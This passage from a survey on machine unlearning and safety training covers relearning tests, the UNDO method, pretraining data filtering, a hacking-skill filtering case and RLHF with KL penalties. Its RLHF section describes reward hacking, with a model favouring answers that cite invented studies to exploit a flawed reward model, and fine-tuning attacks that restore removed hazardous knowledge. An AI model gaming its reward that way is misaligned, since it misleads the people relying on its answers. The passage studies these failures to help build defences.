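In the language setting, the aim was to remove Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean web pages. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English pages.

In the arithmetic setting, the aim was to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million parameters. The original model was trained on English text and problems covering all four operations, written as equations, such as 36 / 9 = 4, or as word problems, such as sharing cookies among students. The oracle was trained on only the addition and subtraction problems, with extra English text replacing multiplication and division.

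Lee and colleagues then compared three models in each setting:

| Model | Starting weights | Trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Data without the unwanted skill |
| Knowing copy | Those of the original model | The oracle's outputs |
| Fresh copy | Random | The oracle's outputs |

At every token of a text, the oracle gives a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusted the copy to minimize

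average of KL(P_oracle ‖ P_copy)

over text of both kinds, so in the language setting the copies learned to respond to Korean as a model that can't read it would. The copying ran for a full pass through the English and Korean text. By the end, the KL divergence was close to zero for both copies in both settings.

The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the removed material for 500 steps. For Korean, this was about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of what the original was trained on. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the one that recovered the most. The knowing copy relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, while the fresh copy relearned at about the oracle's speed.

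The fresh copy is the control. Both copies trained on the same outputs and ended up giving nearly the same answers, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. A full pass of training had changed how the knowing copy responded to Korean text without erasing what it had learned from that text.

### How equal outputs can hide different weights

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is y = a × b × x, where a holds some knowledge and b controls how much of it reaches the output. The original model has a = 5 and b = 1. Training it to output zero only requires setting b to 0. An oracle that never learned anything might have a = 0.1 and b = 0. Both models then output zero for every x.

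We next fine-tune both models on one example, x = 1 with the correct answer 5, using the loss ½(y − 5)². The gradient for b is (y − 5) × a, which is −25 in the treated model and −0.5 in the oracle. After one step of size 0.01, b is 0.25 in the treated model and 0.005 in the oracle, so their outputs are 1.25 and 0.0005. We could not have predicted this difference by comparing the models' outputs before fine-tuning, even on every input.

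The same thing happens on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned unlearned models on a mixture of deleted and retained answers. They measured *extraction strength*, roughly the share of a deleted answer that a model can complete word for word from its beginning. These are their averages for a model with three billion parameters:

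| Model | Usefulness before relearning | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| Gradient difference | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| FRP | 0.499 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Before relearning, the RMU model scored almost the same as the retrained model on both measures. After relearning, the RMU model could complete most of the deleted text, while the retrained model had barely changed.

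FRP, the paper's own method, sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the deleted answers than for the retained ones. It resisted relearning best, but it made the model considerably less useful.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that image classifiers resist relearning better when unlearning moves their weights farther from the original. Chen and colleagues object that random damage also moves weights a long way. Across 30 unlearned language models, distance had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the amount relearned. A score for whether the changes fell on the weights most important to the deleted answers had a correlation of −0.78, and still −0.74 without the FRP models, which the score might have favored.

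They explain this with the same arithmetic as in the two-weight model. The gradient for a weight has the activation that feeds into it as a factor. If that activation is near zero on the fine-tuning data, training barely moves the weight, and an earlier change to it survives. The argument is weaker when someone fine-tunes on the deleted data itself, because that data activates those inputs again.

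### Suppressing first, then copying into a fresh network

The fresh copy resisted relearning, but making it required an oracle. Lee and colleagues next asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could replace the oracle. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called *distillation*, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

They suppressed the unwanted skill in the original model with gradient difference, RMU or *MaxEnt*, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every token on the forget set. They then distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The distilled models relearned the skill much more slowly than models that had only been suppressed, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle.

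The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic setting, where the distilled model was limited by the quality of the suppressed model it copied. That suppressed model scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

The suppressed models didn't imitate the oracle. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, and gradient difference raised it above 30. There is no particular reason to expect either result from an English-only model. Distillation can therefore produce a model that relearns much like the oracle without answering like it, the reverse of what happened with the knowing copy.

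The method mainly saves labeling. To train an oracle, a developer has to sort the entire training set into wanted and unwanted material. Suppression needed labels for less than 0.01% of it, and distillation can use the rest unlabeled. But the student takes as many training steps as the original did, so the method saves little computation.

### UNDO: damaging the weights and repairing them

To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged version of the suppressed model. They call the method *UNDO*, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After suppression, it sets the weights to

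θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α (between 0 and 1) sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. The main experiments used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 then give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weight, and shrinking alone (β = 0) can also work.

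Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the retained skill, or until it has gone through the training data once. More damage makes the student harder to repair but also harder to retrain on the unwanted skill. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, but α had to be at least 0.55 for arithmetic.

At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining needs. That figure excludes training the original model, which a developer would already have. Several rival methods, including RepNoise, looked good immediately after unlearning but lost much of their effect over 500 steps of relearning.

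The results on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters, and tried seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the average score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88%. Other methods balanced safety and usefulness about as well.

They had to use α = 0.25 because the model didn't recover from more damage:

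| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the value Lee and colleagues used for their main comparisons on Korean and arithmetic, Gemma scored no better than guessing. They blame a lack of training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion it was originally trained on, while the Korean experiment needed about 35% of the original amount at the same α. For Gemma, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used. A large company could afford that much training, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work.

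### Comparing internal representations

A network's *representation* of an image is the list of activations just before the layer that chooses a label. Different representations can lead to the same output. If the final layer adds two activations, (3, 1) and (5, −1) both give 4. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a model can match a retrained one on every output and still differ from it internally. The paper then measures how much real unlearned models differ from retrained ones.

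They removed one class from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained ten models without that class for comparison. Comparing activations one by one would be meaningless, because two networks can store the same feature in different places. Yong and colleagues instead used *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the two models' representations of the same images, one image per row. Then

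CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖).

Each entry of XXᵀ measures the similarity between one model's representations of two images. CKA is high if the same pairs of images have similar representations in both models, and its maximum is 1.

They also trained a linear probe to recognize the deleted class from each model's representations. In a relearning test, they trained each model with five images of the class and counted the passes through the data until it recognized 90% of new images of the class.

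| Model | Accuracy on deleted class | CKA with retrained models, deleted class | Probe accuracy on deleted class | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 98.2% | not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 45.1% | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 70.2% | 15–16 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 74.7% | never |

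All four unlearned models also kept at least 96.9% accuracy on the other classes, so they all looked successful from their outputs. But none had a CKA within the range of 0.78 to 0.84 found among the retrained models.

SCRUB, the method by Kurmanji and colleagues, had a lower CKA than the original model, which had forgotten nothing. It also changed the representations of images it was supposed to leave alone. Their average moved 4.6 times as far as retraining moved it, and in a partly opposite direction. Accuracy on those images was still 99%, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this overshoot.

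But the internal measures disagree. SCRUB was almost identical to the retrained model by the probe, yet it relearned the deleted class about ten times as fast and lost all its accuracy on the other classes while doing so. Amnesiac was the farthest from retraining by CKA, and the probe could still find the deleted class, but the model never relearned it within the test. SSD and POUR-D are better evidence for the authors' view that internal differences matter in practice, since both relearned faster than the retrained models while staying more accurate on other classes. Even this evidence is thin, because each method had only three runs and three of the ten retrained models never reached the 90% mark.

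### What would count as a full match

The strictest answer compares weights. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the (ε, δ) definition of closeness to retraining, under which no set of weights may be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The definition therefore covers learning speed, since the weights that relearn Korean within, say, 100 steps are one such set. It also covers representations and outputs, which depend only on the weights and the input.

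The definition still depends on choosing the right reference. Triantafillou and colleagues separate *untraining*, which removes the influence of listed examples, from *unlearning*, which removes a whole behavior given some examples of it. If a developer lists 100 Korean documents, the reference for untraining is a model trained on all the other Korean documents, which can still use the language, while the reference for unlearning is a model trained on no Korean. Lee and colleagues' oracle fits both descriptions because their forget set was all the Korean text. A model can learn to detect edges in images from almost any picture, so there may be no sensible set of examples to leave out for that ability.

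Methods that use only the forget set can't reliably achieve such a match. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the same datasets in different orders. For a simple linear model, they proved that gradient ascent on the forget set makes the predictions of two such models diverge exponentially, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model. Order also mattered in language models. In a one-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the targeted answers by 5.3 to 7.9 when other training had followed the forget set, but by only 0.18 when the forget set had come last. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, such as distillation.

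Developers can also overshoot by making a model relearn deleted material more slowly than the reference model would learn it. *UNO* (2025) ran relearning tests on image generators and compared them with a retrained oracle. Every unlearned model recovered less of the deleted class than the oracle did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, which aims for the slowest possible relearning, repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, much as UNDO does once. Relearning more slowly than the oracle is a bonus when the deleted material is a dangerous skill, but if it is a personal record, anyone holding the weights could infer from the slow relearning that something had been removed.

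### If nobody else can fine-tune the model

Yong and colleagues accept that output tests remain useful when a company keeps its weights private and its customers see only outputs. But private weights can leak, and the researchers point out that many developers publish their weights and that an auditor checking a deletion may also have access to them.

The company itself may bring the knowledge back by accident during a routine update. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retained data alone. It stayed at 50% in a model retrained without those examples. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model with a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on retained answers raised the extraction strength of the RMU version from 0.105 to 0.412 but left the retrained model's unchanged at about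 0.06.

Relearning tests can also provide evidence about a model's vulnerability to prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks that the evaluators had held back. A model that relearns suspiciously fast therefore deserves a closer look even if no customer will fine-tune it. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a working prompt exists for any particular one. If the company tests the model again after each of its own updates, fast relearning alone is a weak reason to pay for distillation, which costs most of what retraining would.

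## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

A company that hasn't trained its model yet can avoid most of that cost by removing the dangerous documents first. The resulting model is the reference that unlearning methods are meant to match. But the filter may remove the wrong documents, and a model trained without any dangerous documents may still be dangerous.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to weapons out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of specialist and high-quality text.

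The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen", which a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget text. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier processes the remaining documents and selects which to remove. Looking up words takes little computation and leaves the classifier with under 10% of the documents, so the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

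O'Brien and colleagues tried two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the final portion. The weak filter did the same to the main data but used the classifier on the final portion, where it removed 5.0%. The filtered models saw some of the remaining documents more than once so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

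The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models couldn't reliably guess from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

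The filtered models scored at chance on the second test. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that makes a model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. Suppression thus lowered the multiple-choice score more than never training on the material did. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

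When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the WMDP biology text, the filtered models resisted relearning the material better than the circuit-breaking models did. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

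This protection is still modest in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data on real weapons to be harder to get than the computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered models more resistant to relearning by adding rewritten biology documents full of errors to the training data. The false documents seemed to help slightly, but they often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

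### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. No combination of defenses held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the question.

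The filtered models' answers meet the matching target, since a person who has never studied virology can also find an answer in an abstract, but they fail the suppression target. How much that failure matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for the right passage gains little from the model, because they could read the passage themselves. That is less reassuring if the model can combine dozens of papers that the attacker wouldn't understand.

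A company that keeps its weights private could use this ability by training one filtered model and giving only approved researchers access to a database of the missing material.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to find harmful documents and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance", while the models kept their useful abilities.

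The raw scores were 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If chance is 25%, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model's remaining advantage could come from ordinary science, test-taking tricks or documents that the classifier missed, and only the missed documents would be an error by the filter.

Outsiders know little about how widely companies use filtering. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large AI companies could afford this work but reveal very little about their training data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model.

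### Labeling errors and lost neighbors

Every filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags for removal are hazardous.

The missed documents may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite data poisoning research that found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and datasets get larger. A filter that misses 2% of 10,000 dangerous documents leaves 200 in the training data. If the dataset becomes ten times as large, the same filter leaves 2,000.

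To measure the damage to neighboring subjects, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. A weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strict filter kept out more biology but did the most damage to those neighboring subjects. Even the weak filter did some damage to them. The reference model would share some of that loss, because a model that has never read any biology will understand less medicine.

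### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving the dangerous documents in the training data but controlling which weights they adjust. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. In gradient routing, the developer multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, so that these documents adjust only a part of the network set aside for them, and deletes that part after training.

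Shilov and colleagues use a version called *Selective Gradient Masking*, or SGTM, which treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | What training does |
|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | Updates only the set-aside weights |
| Labeled safe | Switches off the set-aside weights and updates the others |
| Unlabeled | Updates all the weights |

Training on safe text with the set-aside weights switched off prepares the network to work without them. In the Wikipedia model, these weights made up only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer.

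The main advantage over filtering is that the set-aside weights also absorb much of what the model learns from dangerous documents that nobody labeled. As a simplified example, suppose a model's knowledge of one fact is f + r, where f is a set-aside weight, r is an ordinary weight and the correct total is 1. Labeled documents have already raised f to 0.9, while r is still 0. An unlabeled document with the same fact produces an error of 0.1, and training corrects it by raising both weights equally. However many such documents follow, r never exceeds 0.05, so deleting f removes nearly all of the fact. If the developer had filtered out the labeled documents instead, there would be no f, and the unlabeled ones would have raised r to 1.

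Cloud and colleagues found this effect in a language model with 303 million parameters. They routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's hidden states, but that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related places. In a separate test on children's stories, gradient routing did better than filtering when only some of the stories had labels, although they treated filtering with complete labels as the "gold standard".

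Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the ordinary weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. That was 144 million tokens. After they deleted the set-aside weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

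965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Leakage under filtering is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Under the alternative method, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny, and nobody can be confident that the trend continues to models thousands of times larger.

Shilov and colleagues say SGTM should make a model behave as if it had never seen the removed data, so they don't expect it to beat a perfect filter. In the Spanish experiment they could train such a reference model, and with 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, SGTM came very close to it. They couldn't do this for Wikipedia, which has no perfect labels. There, SGTM produced a higher loss on biology than even the strict filter, and they count this as better removal. They may be right, since articles on other subjects contain some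 biology that both filters would leave in. But deleting weights can also damage predictions in ways that never seeing the data wouldn't, and the loss alone doesn't show whether the increase comes from better removal or from this damage.

The relearning test is more informative. It measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed to get back to the unfiltered model's loss:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
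|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The model trained with SGTM relearned biology as slowly as the strictly filtered model and kept some of the related knowledge that the strict filter removed. However, SGTM made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient.

Filtering also requires the developer to commit before training. If approved virologists later need the missing knowledge, or a new danger comes to light, a company that filtered its data may have to train again. (If the full model already exists, distilling a suppressed version of it produces something like a filtered model with less compute than retraining.) SGTM partly solves this problem, because one run gives the company both a full model and a restricted one. But the company still has to choose the topic in advance, so it can't use SGTM on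 a danger it discovers later.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

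*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's report that its model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release but kept the general coding tasks.

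Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
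| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

The score rose by 57.2 points over K3 with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. But removing it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

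The filtered version had still seen some material about hacking. It started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and Moonshot filtered only the training data that came afterward. The US standards agency NIST reports, though, that British and American government evaluators found K3 well behind the leading models at developing exploits. The experiment can't show how well a model trained on no security data would do, but general training was enough to take K3 from mediocre to good at hacking.

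Moonshot's filter worked as matching, because the released model is what later training produces without the security material. Yoon and colleagues would call only the last 9.5 points a derived capability of that material. The filter mostly failed as suppression, because a model that solves 81% of these tasks is a capable hacking tool.

Moonshot's stated aim differed from both. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This compares the model with the best that other companies have released, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

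That comparison overlooks that the developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and cut them off, whereas nobody can do that with downloaded weights. Other open models are therefore the more relevant comparison. On Moonshot's test, removing the security material moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the released K3.1 Pro scored 64% on a cybersecurity index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 57% for a version of the same DeepSeek model. By that measure, Moonshot extended what people can do with open weights.

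### Removing facts and removing skills

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* than at Moonshot, probably largely because the tests require different things. To answer one WMDP question, a model has to know which mutations researchers observed in a bird flu experiment. It can't work that out through intelligence alone, so it has to have read about the result. Moonshot's test supplies a program's source code, where the flaw is visible. The test therefore resembles the biology questions with the abstract in the prompt, which the filtered models also answered well. A hacking model can also run the program to see whether its attack works, and try again if it doesn't.

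O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Skill at finding software flaws, by contrast, comes from almost all of a model's training data about programming. Filtering it out would also remove much of the model's ability to write code, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

The line between facts and skills may move as models improve. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak even for their time. A much stronger model might be able to work out some of what the filter removed from ordinary textbooks that remain in the training data. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want the experiment repeated with larger models.

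Filtering has also worked poorly against bad tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. Earlier researchers had found that filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. Producing toxic text also requires no special knowledge, because a model can insult someone with ordinary words that no filter would remove.

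## Reward training with a KL penalty toward the starting model

Developers usually deal with bad tendencies after the main training run, by rewarding a model for good answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model* that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

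The difference between two scores expresses a predicted preference. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurement that can differ from what people want. The reward model was trained on only a limited number of comparisons, so it gives some bad answers high scores, and a language model trained only to raise its score tends to produce them.

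Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the score. Training then maximizes

J(π) = [average of r(y) over answers from π] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Papers on RLHF call π₀ the "reference model", and here the name fits the sense of a model to stay close to. Unlike a model retrained without certain data, π₀ already exists, so the developer only has to keep a frozen copy.

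That also makes the distance easy to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate, which compares the log-probabilities of each token under the two models. A token with probability 0.4 under the current model and 0.1 under the starting one adds ln 4, about 1.4 nats, to an answer's total, while a token that has become less likely subtracts from it. Averaging these totals over many answers written by the current model gives the KL divergence.

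### The target is a reweighted copy of the starting model

The penalty alone would be lowest if the model never changed. With the reward included, the best model is a different one, which a short derivation identifies. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π₀(y) + β ln Z.

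Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term vanishes only if π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) conclude in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reward training with a KL penalty trains the model to match a target distribution. This target is the starting model updated by the reward, as a prior belief is updated by evidence. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward would always give the single highest-scoring answer. They argue that this collapse would be a fault even if the reward were perfect, because people want a language model to produce varied text.

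They also distinguish two ways training can fail. The developer may choose the wrong π*, or may choose the right one but not reach it.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers a medical question in one of three ways. A good answer scores 1 and a mediocre one scores 0. The third kind cites invented studies, but the reward model scores it as if it were careful research, giving it a 4. The starting model gives these answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

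At β = 1, the three products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) are 0.70 × e ≈ 1.903, 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 and 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.546. Their sum, Z, is 2.739, so the exploiting answer has a probability of 0.546/2.739, or about 20%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| | Good | Mediocre | Exploiting | Average score | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.74 | 0 |
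| β = 2 | 76.0% | 19.1% | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| β = 1 | 69.5% | 10.6% | 19.9% | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.7% | 0.8% | 84.5% | 3.53 | 3.49 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score rises, but the share of good answers peaks and then falls. A developer who saw only the scores would pick the worst model in the table. At β = 1, the exploiting answer is already 20 times as common as in the starting model, although the KL divergence between the two models is less than half a nat.

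### Removing a rare behavior costs almost nothing

Now suppose the developer corrects the reward model so that answers with invented studies score very badly. The model can eliminate these answers with the smallest KL penalty by scaling up the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, to 0.70/0.99 and 0.29/0.99. Every answer the model still gives is then 1/0.99 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is −ln(0.99), about 0.01 nats.

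In general, eliminating a behavior with probability p costs at least

−ln(1 − p).

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that the scaled-up version, which he calls the *filtered model*, is the closest model to the original among those that never show the behavior. The penalty for suppressing a rare behavior is therefore almost zero. A model that always gave the rare answer would have a KL divergence from the original of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

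The penalty is this small because KL(π ‖ π₀) averages only over answers that the trained model still gives. KL(π₀ ‖ π) would be infinite if training completely eliminated any answer the starting model gives, even a rare one.

Common faults are harder to remove. Eliminating the mediocre answers would require a KL divergence of −ln(0.71), about 0.34 nats, which is 34 times as much as eliminating the exploiting ones. For any β, the formula for π* preserves the ratio of probabilities between two answers with the same reward. A fault that is common in the starting model and that raters cannot see will therefore survive. The filtered model in the example still gives a mediocre answer 29.3% of the time.

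A KL penalty toward the starting model is awkward for unlearning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model forget, but its KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, which still knows the facts to be removed. If the original model gives a deleted fact 99% of the time when asked, training it never to do so raises the KL divergence on that prompt to at least −ln(0.01), or 4.6 nats. The penalty for forgetting is therefore largest for the facts the model knew best.

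### Overshooting the filtered model

Many tasks have a pass-or-fail reward, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. For these tasks, π* approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. The filtered model always passes and keeps the variety of the original's correct answers. But Dymetman argues that training in practice can produce a model with less variety, because a network may be unable to represent the filtered model and can easily learn to repeat a few correct answers.

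He shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last tokens are equal. The trained model generates each token from only the one before it, so it has no record of the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three of the nine passing sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 0, 0, 0. By then, its distance from the filtered model had fallen and then risen.

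Dymetman offers this as an explanation for the common finding that, after reinforcement learning, reasoning models more often solve a problem on the first try but can solve fewer problems than before when given many tries. He extends the small example to large models as a qualitative prediction, without a proof.

He also points out that β is hard to interpret. For a 90% pass rate, the formula requires β = 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first team to use RLHF on language models chose a target KL divergence instead of choosing β directly, then raised or lowered β by up to 2% per update to stay near the target.

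### Over-optimization in the 2022 experiments

Good answers rise and fall in real training much as they do in the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model on a proxy's scores while also tracking the gold score.

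The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the gold score during reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). For instance, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 nats and is back to its starting value at about 55.

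Larger proxies and more labels improved the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but didn't over-optimize more.

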